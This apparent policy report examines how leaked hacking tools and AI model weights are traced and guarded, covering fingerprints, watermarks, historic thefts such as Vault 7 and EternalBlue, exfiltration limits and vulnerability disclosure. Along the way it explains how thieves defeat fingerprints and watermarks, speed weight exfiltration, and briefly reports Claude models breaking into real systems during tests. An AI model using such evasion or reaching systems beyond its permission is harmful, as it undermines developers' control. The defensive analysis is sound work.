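The search works only while the developer still has the logs. In the Shellter case, 66 days passed between the earliest sample's start date and Elastic's article. A developer that kept records for only 30 days, the period Anthropic requires by default for Mythos 5.2, would have deleted its late April records by then. Keeping records longer is also risky, because a security team's sessions may describe unpatched flaws that a thief could exploit.

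| Mark | What an investigator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Account log | An output from the attack, and logs that go back far enough | The user borrowed an account or spread the work over several |
| Fingerprint in the weights | A way to question the suspect model | The thief runs the model privately or filters its answers |
| Watermark in the text | Enough unaltered text, and the secret key | Someone rewrites the text |

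If a developer gives customers the weights, it needs a mark inside the model. Most such fingerprints are secret questions and answers. In Chain & Hash, a method by Russinovich and Salem, the developer writes the questions, uses a hash to pick each answer from a list of 256, and trains the model to give those answers. The hash makes it hard for a dishonest developer to choose answers afterwards that match somebody else's model.

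*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested this method with ten questions and 1,920 training examples. Many of the examples put other text around a question so that the model would learn to recognise it there. The researchers asked each question once and counted the model as marked if at least two answers matched. They also report results after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Match rates were 60 to 90 per cent at both eight and four bits per weight. Even the lowest rate would mean six matches out of ten, and only two are needed. The method's public release was incomplete, so the researchers had to reconstruct parts of it.

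Two matches may be too few for a developer with many customers. Suppose an unmarked model picked its answers at random from the list of 256. The chance of at least two matches in ten would be:

1 − (255/256)^10 − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)^9 ≈ 0.07 per cent

That is low for a single test. But if the developer had 1,000 customers, each with different questions, and checked the suspect model against all of them, the chance of at least one false match would be 49 per cent. Requiring three matches would reduce it to 0.7 per cent. These figures are pessimistic, because real models would rarely pick an answer from the list by accident. Still, a developer needs a stricter test to accuse one customer out of a thousand than to recognise its own model.

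Further training is a harder test than quantization, because it changes the weights in ways the developer can't predict. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) trained marked models further on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations. Most of the models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly, and the fingerprints also survived quantization. But these datasets are unrelated to the secret questions, so the result is better evidence that fingerprints survive when a thief adapts the model for another use than when a thief tries to erase them.

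A thief who finds the secret questions can train the model to answer them differently. *iSeal* (2025) tries to prevent this with a fingerprint that responds only to someone with a secret key, which should also stop outsiders from falsely claiming to own the model. Its tests used only three guessed keys, far fewer than a determined thief would try.

All these methods require the developer to query the suspect model. That is easy if a company sells access to a stolen model under another name, but outsiders can't query a model that a gang runs on its own machines. The Cobalt Strike watermark, by contrast, ends up on the victim's computer along with the beacon.

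### Watermarks in the model's text

A watermark in the text can reach the victim too. In a common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves, with a new division at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. In *n* words of ordinary text about half are favoured, so a count of *g* gives the score:

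z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 140 of 200 words are favoured, the score is about 5.7, which ordinary text would reach by chance less than once in 100 million times. If each of 1,000 customers has a different key, the chance that any key would match by accident is still below one in 100,000.

Watermarking is more useful for tracing reports and long explanations than for tracing exploit code. The rules of a programming language leave the model fewer choices, and compiling the code removes comments and often variable names. An attacker can also have another model rewrite the code. Someone who has stolen the weights can run them without the watermarking software.

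A model trained on watermarked text can also carry a trace of the watermark, because it picks up the same slight preferences in word choice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that, with access to the new model's weights, this training could be detected even when only 5 per cent of the text was watermarked, with a risk of false alarm below one in 100,000. This could help a developer prove that a rival had distilled its model, and using a separate watermark key for each customer might show whose account had supplied the text. But the rival would keep its model, and could weaken the evidence by rewriting the text before training.

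### Collusion and shared accounts

Two customers can compare their copies to find the differences, which are likely to include the mark. They can then blank or mix those parts so that the result matches neither customer's copy. Customers with separately fingerprinted copies of a model could try something similar by averaging the weights.

Developers can design marks that still expose at least one of the colluders, but the marks have to be long. Tardos proved in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003) that the required length grows with the square of the number of colluders, so a mark that resists ten of them has to be about 25 times as long as one that resists two. A four-byte number is far too short for either. The ten questions in a model fingerprint are probably too few to hold such a code.

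Users of a hosted model have no copies to compare, but they can split an attack across several accounts. One account might ask for help finding a flaw and another for help turning it into an exploit, and neither log would look alarming. The developer can sometimes link the accounts through payment details, network addresses or the code passed between them, but this requires searching across customers as well as within each one's history.

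An account log also can't show who was using the account. If employees share a login, the log identifies only their company, and if an intruder stole the login, it identifies the victim. Personal accounts with phishing-resistant login, which OpenAI and Anthropic now require from many of their cyber customers, make both problems less common. A developer can suspend an account as soon as a mark matches, but it should find out who used the account before accusing the customer.

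### After the maker finds the leaker

A maker that knows which customer leaked a copy can refuse them updates, end the contract and perhaps sue. It can also check whether its vetting missed something about that customer that is also true of others. These steps limit future losses. Shellter kept its next version from the customer but had no way to disable the copy that criminals already had.

The developer of a hosted model can close a user's account and check its logs to see what the user obtained. It can then warn the makers of any software the model wrote an exploit for. No vendor of downloaded software can reconstruct a leak in that much detail. Even after a warning, any exploits the user saved remain usable until patches are installed.

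A fingerprint on leaked weights is mainly useful against people who care about the law. A cloud company that learns it is hosting a stolen model will probably remove it, and a business that bought access may stop using it. Criminals who run the model on their own hardware have little reason to care which customer it came from. Shellter's tool had been on sale on the crime forum for about seven weeks when the company confirmed the leak in July 2025, and penalizing the customer could not get the program back from the buyers.

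## Guarding the tool against theft

A watermark can identify a careless customer, but it doesn't help when someone steals the tool from its maker. The best-documented thefts of state-grade hacking tools happened at two American intelligence agencies and a defence contractor. Both the CIA and the contractor learned of the thefts from outsiders.

### The Shadow Brokers

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published files they attributed to the Equation Group, a hacking team widely believed to be part of the NSA. Schneier's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* describes the files as mostly installation scripts, settings for command-and-control servers, and exploits for particular routers and firewalls. Some of the tools' names matched those in documents Edward Snowden had leaked.

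The group offered the rest to the highest bidder, then released more over the following months. In April 2017 it published a large final set, according to Symantec's *Buckeye*. The set included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that lets an attacker return to a compromised machine, and FuzzBunch, a framework for managing such tools. It also included EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that attackers used in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak a month later.

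The thieves reportedly took the material in 2013, but how they got it is disputed. According to CCDCOE, hackers may have broken into a staging server (a machine the NSA used as a base for attacks), or an NSA employee may have used the tools on a remote computer and left them there by mistake. ENISA cautioned in October 2016 that finding the true origin of the files was as hard as working out who was behind an attack.

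These explanations call for different precautions. A staging server sits outside the agency's defences, so an agency should put as little on it as possible. To guard against an employee's mistake, it should have someone check that operators clean up after themselves. The leaks also included an analyst's working directory from a break-in at the SWIFT banking network. Such files would be out of place on a server that needs only attack tools, so the group may have had more than one source.

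### Losing an exploit by using it

Symantec, a security company, later found that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had used some of the same tools before the leak. On 31 March 2016, four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, Buckeye used a variant of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

Buckeye's variant supported newer versions of Windows than the leaked one and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thinks the original authors may have added. Buckeye installed it with a program called Bemstour, which exploited two Windows flaws. Two of the leaked Equation Group exploits also used the first flaw. The second was a zero-day that Symantec discovered and reported to Microsoft in September 2018. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which suggests it had only a few of the Equation Group's tools.

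Symantec thinks Buckeye may have recorded an Equation Group attack as it crossed a network and built its own version from the recording. It found less support for the other possibilities, that Buckeye got the tools from a poorly secured server or a rogue insider. The evidence is circumstantial, based on the timing of the attacks and how the tools were built. But the explanation is plausible, because an exploit has to reach the victim's machine to work, and a victim who records the traffic has a copy to study.

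A maker can't remove this risk by securing its own network. It can only reduce it by using its best exploits sparingly and avoiding targets that are likely to be watching. A hosted AI model is less exposed to this risk, because a company attacked with an exploit the model wrote may capture the exploit but doesn't get the model's weights. A rival could learn from the model's answers through distillation, but that takes far more material than one recorded attack.

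The tools also stayed in use after Buckeye seemed to have disappeared. Its known activity stopped in mid-2017, and that November the US indicted three alleged members. But someone kept using Bemstour and the DoublePulsar variant until at least September 2018. The newest Bemstour sample Symantec found dates from March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw. Symantec doesn't know whether Buckeye carried on in secret or passed the tools to another group.

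### The CIA's review of Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of hacking tools, known as Vault 7, from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. A CIA task force completed a review of the loss that October. Prosecutors later used a redacted excerpt of the review in court, and Senator Wyden (2020) published the excerpt with a letter to the Director of National Intelligence.

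The task force concluded that a CIA employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. It couldn't narrow that range because nobody had monitored what users did on the development network that held the tools. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

The CIA didn't notice the loss for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced it. The task force admitted that if a hostile state had taken the data and published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

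The security failures were basic. Users shared administrators' passwords, and the CIA had no effective controls on removable drives. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely, and most of the sensitive tools had no barriers between them, so one person could reach far more than their work required. The centre had also made no plans to limit the damage if its tools leaked.

The CIA protected its office network much better than its development network, which held the hacking tools. To work faster, the agency had let the teams behind its operational systems decide how to police themselves, and no single officer had the power to secure all its systems. Yet the development network had passed certification and met every requirement the agency had at the time, so anyone who judged it by its paperwork would have thought it was secure.

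The CIA also missed warning signs about insiders. The task force found that medical staff, personnel managers, security officers and counterintelligence officers did not always combine what they knew. The agency paid special attention to administrators of the office network, but not to the developers who had extraordinary access to the tools.

WikiLeaks published descriptions of 35 tools and a limited amount of source code. The task force believed WikiLeaks had everything from two parts of the network, a code repository and a site where staff shared documents. It thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which held the final versions of all the tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to remove. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools even though the newer ones in the folder would have been easier to exploit.

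The argument from size is the weakest of these. A thief who could take 34 terabytes, the task force's upper estimate, could have taken several more to get the folder. Size would have been a serious obstacle only if the actual loss was near the lower estimate. But the argument applies more strongly to AI models, because their weights are very large and a thief needs nearly all of them.

The CIA's recommendations included separating its tools and limiting each one to the people who needed it. Reform was slow across the intelligence agencies. In June 2020 Wyden complained that they had still not protected their public web domains with multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. In January 2019 Homeland Security had given other federal agencies ten days to do this. Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from such orders because it assumed they would do better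 than other agencies.

### The insider at Trenchant

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, kept its exploits on a network not connected to the internet, but its general manager, Peter Williams, was able to take them off it. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the tools, activity and logs on the network.

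In April 2022, Williams contacted Operation Zero, the Russian broker that the US later sanctioned. He used a false name and agreed to sell the first tool for $240,000 in cryptocurrency. The broker promised to pay more once it had confirmed that the exploit worked, and to pay for updates. A contract for the second tool was worth $2 million. Over three years he sold eight tools under contracts worth up to $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million.

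The payments for updates gave Williams a reason to keep stealing. A broker will pay for a supplier who can get around each new patch. Stolen weights need no such updates, so a single theft could be enough. The developer would then have fewer chances to catch the thief.

In October 2024, two and a half years after Williams first contacted the broker, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign dealer had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and had him oversee the person conducting it.

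In early 2025 Williams told a developer on a video call that Trenchant was suspending him, and the company later dismissed him. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome. Williams let him take the blame and kept selling, even after discovering that a South Korean broker was reselling some of the same code.

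The FBI's separate investigation eventually caught Williams. In June 2025 he agreed to sell the eighth tool for $500,000, and he sent it to the broker only days before meeting federal agents. In an interview on 2 July, he told them that an insider could have carried the code out on a phone or external drive, and he later admitted that he had done this himself. On 6 August agents confronted him with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

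A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He must also pay $11.3 million in restitution, as Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

Disconnecting a network from the internet keeps out remote intruders, but it doesn't stop a trusted person from copying files to a portable drive. Trenchant could have required a second person to approve every copy and sent the access logs to someone Williams didn't manage. It also needed an investigator independent of everyone with access to the missing tools, including the most senior managers.

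High pay didn't prevent the theft either. Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it. He estimated that two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million, and Operation Zero got all eight for less than 4 per cent of that. The weights of a leading AI model could be worth far more to a state or a rival, which could afford to offer an employee a much larger bribe.

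### How Coruna changed hands

Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, passed through at least three groups in 2025. It contains 23 exploits in five chains, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). Each chain combines several exploits to let an attacker take control of a phone through a web page. Together, the chains cover iPhone software released from September 2019 to December 2023.

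Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used it against carefully chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected iPhone users from a particular area. By the end of the year, financially motivated criminals operating from China had put it on many fake websites, mostly about finance, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location.

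The criminals added software that looked for bank details and could steal from 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. In one case they mistakenly used a debugging version of the kit, which exposed all the exploits and the developers' internal names for them to Google. Google's researchers had seen only parts of the kit while spies were using it selectively, but recovered all of it once criminals used it indiscriminately.

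Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, but it suspects an active market in "second hand" zero-days. The debugging version and the extensive notes in fluent English suggest that somebody passed on the developers' own files. A group that had rebuilt the kit from recorded attacks, as Buckeye may have done with DoublePulsar, would probably have neither. The files could have been stolen, resold or passed on by a dishonest customer, and the kit doesn't show which.

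Coruna's origin is somewhat clearer. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, told reporters that it resembled earlier hacking frameworks from groups affiliated with the US government, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Schneier concludes from this in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* that Coruna is "definitely of US origin". Two anonymous sources don't justify that certainty, although both knew the company's iPhone tools and their account agrees with Cole's analysis.

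Williams may have sold some or all of Coruna, as he was selling Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker in the same years. Prosecutors have never said what his eight tools attacked, though, so Coruna may have leaked some other way.

A second iPhone kit spread in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a chain of exploits for six flaws. Several surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had used the chain since November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The attackers included the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna.

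The users had different versions of DarkSword. For example, customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, could attack iOS 18.7, while the suspected Russian group, whose campaign began later, had a version that only worked up to 18.6. One supplier may have sold the kit to several buyers at different times. If so, nobody needed to steal it, and better security at the supplier would not have stopped it from spreading.

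### Security levels for model weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights and defined each by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who try their luck at many targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state hackers |
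| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and that developers would need help from governments to achieve it. To use RAND's scale, a developer must say which thieves it expects to stop, but a stated level is only a goal. The CIA's development network met all its formal requirements and its hacking tools were still stolen, so the most reliable evidence that a developer has reached a level comes from people who have tried to break in.

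In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. This target was close to RAND's level 3, with the important difference that it left out insiders like Williams, who had broad access and years to use it.

In October 2026, a group of outside researchers called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary that relies on one source. The researchers reached some data in the sales, personnel and IT systems, including staff messages and pay details.

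Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed the access the same day. If this account is right, Anthropic protects its weights better than its office systems, whereas the CIA did the reverse. But a group that reports what it finds may stop much sooner than a thief would. A hostile intruder could also use staff messages and pay details to choose an employee to deceive or bribe.

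A company's AI agents are another kind of insider. Anthropic stated in an April 2026 risk report that it used Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and data generation. It considered whether a model with such access might exploit or tamper with the company's systems on its own, but did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous goals of this kind. An outsider could still trick an agent that can reach the weights, so a developer should restrict its agents' access as strictly as its employees'.

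### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of the weights gives a developer a defence that the makers of exploits don't have. It can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights each day, so that a thief needs a long time to copy them out. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use limits of this kind. The time a thief needs is:

days = size of the file ÷ daily limit

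The table assumes a limit of 10 gigabytes (GB) a day and includes the CIA's estimates of its own loss for comparison.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One exploit | 10 MB | 86 seconds |
| Vault 7, lowest estimate | 180 GB | 18 days |
| Model weights | 1,000 GB (1 TB) | 100 days |
| Vault 7, highest estimate | 34,000 GB (34 TB) | 3,400 days, or about nine years |

Stolen weights are also useless until the copy is nearly complete. Someone who steals half of a collection of exploits can use that half, but a model with half its weights missing doesn't work. A developer that notices the theft on day 50 can therefore still prevent almost all of the damage.

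A daily limit on how much data a machine can send out is only useful if someone investigates when a machine keeps reaching it. The CIA took about a year to learn of its loss, and Trenchant took two and a half years. At either organisation, a thief limited to 10 GB a day could have copied 1 TB in 100 days, long before anyone noticed.

A thief may also need less than 100 days. Storing the weights with a quarter of the usual precision would shrink 1 TB to 250 GB, which takes 25 days to copy out, though the copy may perform somewhat worse. A thief who controls ten machines, each with its own allowance of 10 GB a day, could take the full weights in ten days. The developer should therefore limit the total that leaves all the machines with access to the weights, as well as what leaves each one.

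That total can't be very low, because a hosted model has to send answers to its customers. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 10 GB holds about 2.5 billion tokens, which would sell for $100,000 at Mythos 5.2's output price. A large developer sells much more than that in a day. The developer could send ordinary answers through a separate text-only channel and apply the strict limit to everything else, but it would then need to make sure that a thief couldn't disguise weights as answers.

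These protections don't help if a thief can carry the weights out on a portable drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold 1 TB, and both the CIA and Trenchant failed to stop insiders from using removable storage. A developer has to block such devices on any machine that can read the weights and control who can enter the rooms where those machines are kept.

Limits on outbound data do little against someone who misuses access to the model, because the answers they want are tiny compared with the weights. A long answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, which is what the daily limit allows, on average, every third of a second. Even a rival who collected a billion tokens of answers for distillation would need only 4 GB. To stop these users, a developer has to control who can log in and monitor what they ask for.

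### Mythos Preview and the contractor

The first known unauthorised users of Mythos Preview gained access to the model without stealing its weights. They were a few members of a private online forum, and they began using it on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They also guessed where the model was hosted. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they had learned about Anthropic's usual practices from an earlier leak from another company.

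Bloomberg revealed the incident two weeks later, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. Its source said the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment and had found no sign of activity beyond that environment or of any effect on its own systems.

The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. The incident shows that a determined outsider could probably have used the model, and a state has more resources than hobbyists, but it doesn't show that China got in. The group never had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

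About 40 companies had access to Mythos Preview, but Lindner thought that thousands of their employees could probably use it. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing or losing it in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 86 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for 40 people. A developer that counts only the companies it approved will therefore underestimate the risk.

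Contractors add to this number and often need unusual access. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities may have to use it before release and with its safeguards off. Anthropic had another problem with an outside environment that summer, when Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access in three of these incidents to a third party's misconfigured test environment, and acknowledges a failure of operational security.

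A developer can reduce these risks without giving up outside testing. It can issue each tester a personal login that works only for the assigned model and expires when the job ends, and it can keep the logs itself. It should also not rely on hiding where a model is hosted, since the forum's members guessed that on the first day.

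## Patching and warning before a stolen tool is used

A maker can't take back a stolen tool, but it can help the likely victims prepare. If the tool is an exploit, the maker can tell the software's vendor about the flaw, so that the vendor can release a patch before the attacks begin. The NSA did this for EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. The patch came out a month before the leak, but attackers still used the exploit in two of the most damaging attacks on record.

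### The EternalBlue timeline

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald and based on interviews with former officials. In the early years it often crashed the target computer, and operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft.

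The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after it learned of the theft. When the Shadow Brokers released their first files in August 2016, the Obama administration decided that the NSA should alert affected vendors, because the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value. Microsoft postponed its usual February patches and released MS17-010, which fixed the flaw, on 14 March 2017.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
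|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases MS17-010 | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry was ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself from one computer to the next. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) gives at least 150 countries, and SC Magazine reports more than 300,000 computers. The damage would have been worse if a researcher had not found a way to switch the program off on the evening of the attack.

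In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run NHS hospitals and other services. It locked staff at 34 of them out of their devices, and many of the others shut down their own systems as a precaution. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500.

NotPetya followed six weeks later. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)* explains that it arrived in an update to MeDoc, a tax accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and that 80 per cent of the affected systems were in Ukraine. It also spread through the networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and the drug company Merck lost about $870 million. The White House blamed the Russian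 military, called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, and estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

EternalBlue was only partly responsible for that. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so it could reach patched machines.

### Why so many machines lacked the patch

Unsupported software was a smaller part of the problem than many people assumed. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch in March. About 5 per cent of NHS computers and equipment ran Windows XP, which had no patch until after the attack. Some of these were scanners with Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturer could update them.

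NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, told trusts to install the patch on 17 March and again on 28 April. It couldn't force them to act, and nobody checked whether they had installed it. The agency had already inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. By the evening of 14 May, two days into a national emergency, only 44 per cent of GP practices had applied the necessary patches. The National Audit Office says that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations.

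Normal patching would also have left many computers open. In Kenna Security's data, organisations took an average of 53 days to fix a flaw when the patch came before the exploit. If machines receive a patch at a steady random rate with that average, the share still open after *t* days is:

share still open = e^(−*t*/53)

This gives 56 per cent on the day of the leak, 33 per cent when WannaCry struck and 14 per cent when NotPetya did. In practice some machines never get the patch, so the share falls more slowly towards the end. Experts told CyberScoop in 2017 that EternalBlue would trouble defenders for years.

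The US government might have shortened the delay by explaining why this patch mattered. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure had worked but that no senior official had warned the public how serious the flaw was. Homeland Security did run what one of its officials called an "aggressive awareness campaign" for industry after the patch came out. But when the first NHS alert went out in March, there was no public exploit or attack to show hospitals that this update was more urgent than others. By the second alert, the exploit had been public for two weeks.

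### Whether to tell the vendor sooner

The NSA could have told Microsoft years earlier. In spring 2014 the Obama administration set up what became known as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide together whether to report a flaw to its vendor or keep it for intelligence work. The NSA was using EternalBlue by then. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) criticizes the agency for apparently applying the process only once it could no longer keep the flaw secret.

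The White House published fuller rules in November 2017. Agencies submit newly discovered flaws to a review board, which includes departments such as Commerce and Treasury as well as the intelligence agencies. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it would provide. Every year, it reconsiders the flaws the government is keeping secret. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can exempt a flaw from review.

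The case for keeping flaws secret is that spying on foreign computers requires a way in. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, who ran the agency until 2014, said it reported about 90 per cent of the flaws it found. That figure is only partly reassuring, because an agency has most reason to keep its most powerful exploits, as the NSA did with EternalBlue.

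Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued for disclosure after WannaCry, comparing the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Ari Schwartz, who had worked on the issue at the National Security Council, said governments could no longer expect to keep flaws to themselves for long. Buckeye's activity supports his view. By March 2016, the Chinese group was exploiting one of the same Windows flaws as the NSA, a year before Microsoft patched it.

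Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, pointed out that a flaw in widely used software provides more intelligence but puts more people at risk, so wide use is a reason both to keep the flaw secret and to disclose it. How long the agency expects to keep it secret may matter more. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone else finds or steals the flaw, the chance that this happens within five years is 41 per cent. An agency that discloses a flaw after using it for a year or two gets some of the intelligence at much less risk.

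Warning the vendor only after a theft is riskier, because the agency has to notice the theft first. The Shadow Brokers announced their theft seven months before Microsoft's patch, but the CIA took about a year to learn that its tools had been stolen.

### FireEye's response to its own theft

FireEye, an American security company, announced on 8 December 2020 that hackers probably working for a state had stolen its red team's tools. The same day, it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly detection signatures that other companies could load into their security products. It also listed the known flaws that the tools exploited, so defenders could patch those first.

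FireEye could be this open because the tools contained no zero-days. Every flaw on its list already had a fix, so publishing the list gave attackers little new information. If the NSA had published a signature for EternalBlue before March 2017, the signature might have led attackers to a flaw that had no patch yet. A company that keeps zero-days out of its red team's tools can therefore warn everyone at once after a theft.

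The thieves could read the signatures too and alter the tools until they no longer matched. But this takes skill and time, and anyone who later obtained an unaltered copy would be easier to catch.

FireEye had seen nobody use the stolen tools when it announced the theft, and no attack on the scale of WannaCry has been publicly linked to them since. This is only weak evidence that the countermeasures worked. The same hackers had already entered thousands of organisations through a tampered update to SolarWinds network software, so they may not have needed FireEye's tools. Some of the tools were modified versions of public ones, which makes a stolen copy hard to recognise in an attack. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and spies who use a tool sparingly can avoid notice for years. Symantec didn't report Buckeye's use of the NSA's tools until 2019, three years after it began.

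### Giving defenders the model first

The developer of an AI model can start helping defenders before any theft or rival release. In June 2025, researchers proposed a general version of this called "differential access". They argued that developers should block misuse and also give strong cyber abilities to defenders first. The proposal has three options, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

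| Option | Suitable models | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Defenders who pass checks, under monitoring |
| Deny by default | Highest risk | A select few defenders |

A developer chooses by assessing the model's abilities, its own goals, and how important and how capable each group of defenders is. An important defender, such as a hospital, may have nobody who can use such a model safely, so the proposal also suggests indirect help. For example, a government could run a dangerous model itself and use it to test other organisations' defences, without giving them access.

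Anthropic's Project Glasswing began close to the strictest option, and the company has since moved towards managed access by accepting applications. In August, it also announced a fund of $35 million in model credits for groups that help open-source projects find and patch flaws.

Partners can repair their own software, which speeds up patching. After the first month, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker model. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security service with a public model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But most reports of the partners' results come from Anthropic and the partners themselves, and nobody has published how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

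### What happened to the open-source flaws

The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the first figures to a security mailing list in May, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
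| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers released just over three patches a day during this period. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The estimate is pessimistic because many of the reports were recent and some of the flaws will turn out not to be real.

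VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker count. VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 217 were marked "fixed", only 15 more than in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the rest. Maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more, 193 were still waiting for Anthropic to report them, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

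The counts of 217 and 629 both come from Anthropic's data of 2 November. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That makes it the better measure of patches written, while 217 is the number of entries that have reached the ledger's final stage. Even by the larger count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known patch.

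VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally be a sign that private reporting worked, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. The broader trend gives some support to VulnCheck's interpretation, as its researcher Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year but the number attackers exploited had not.

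### Why maintainers fall behind

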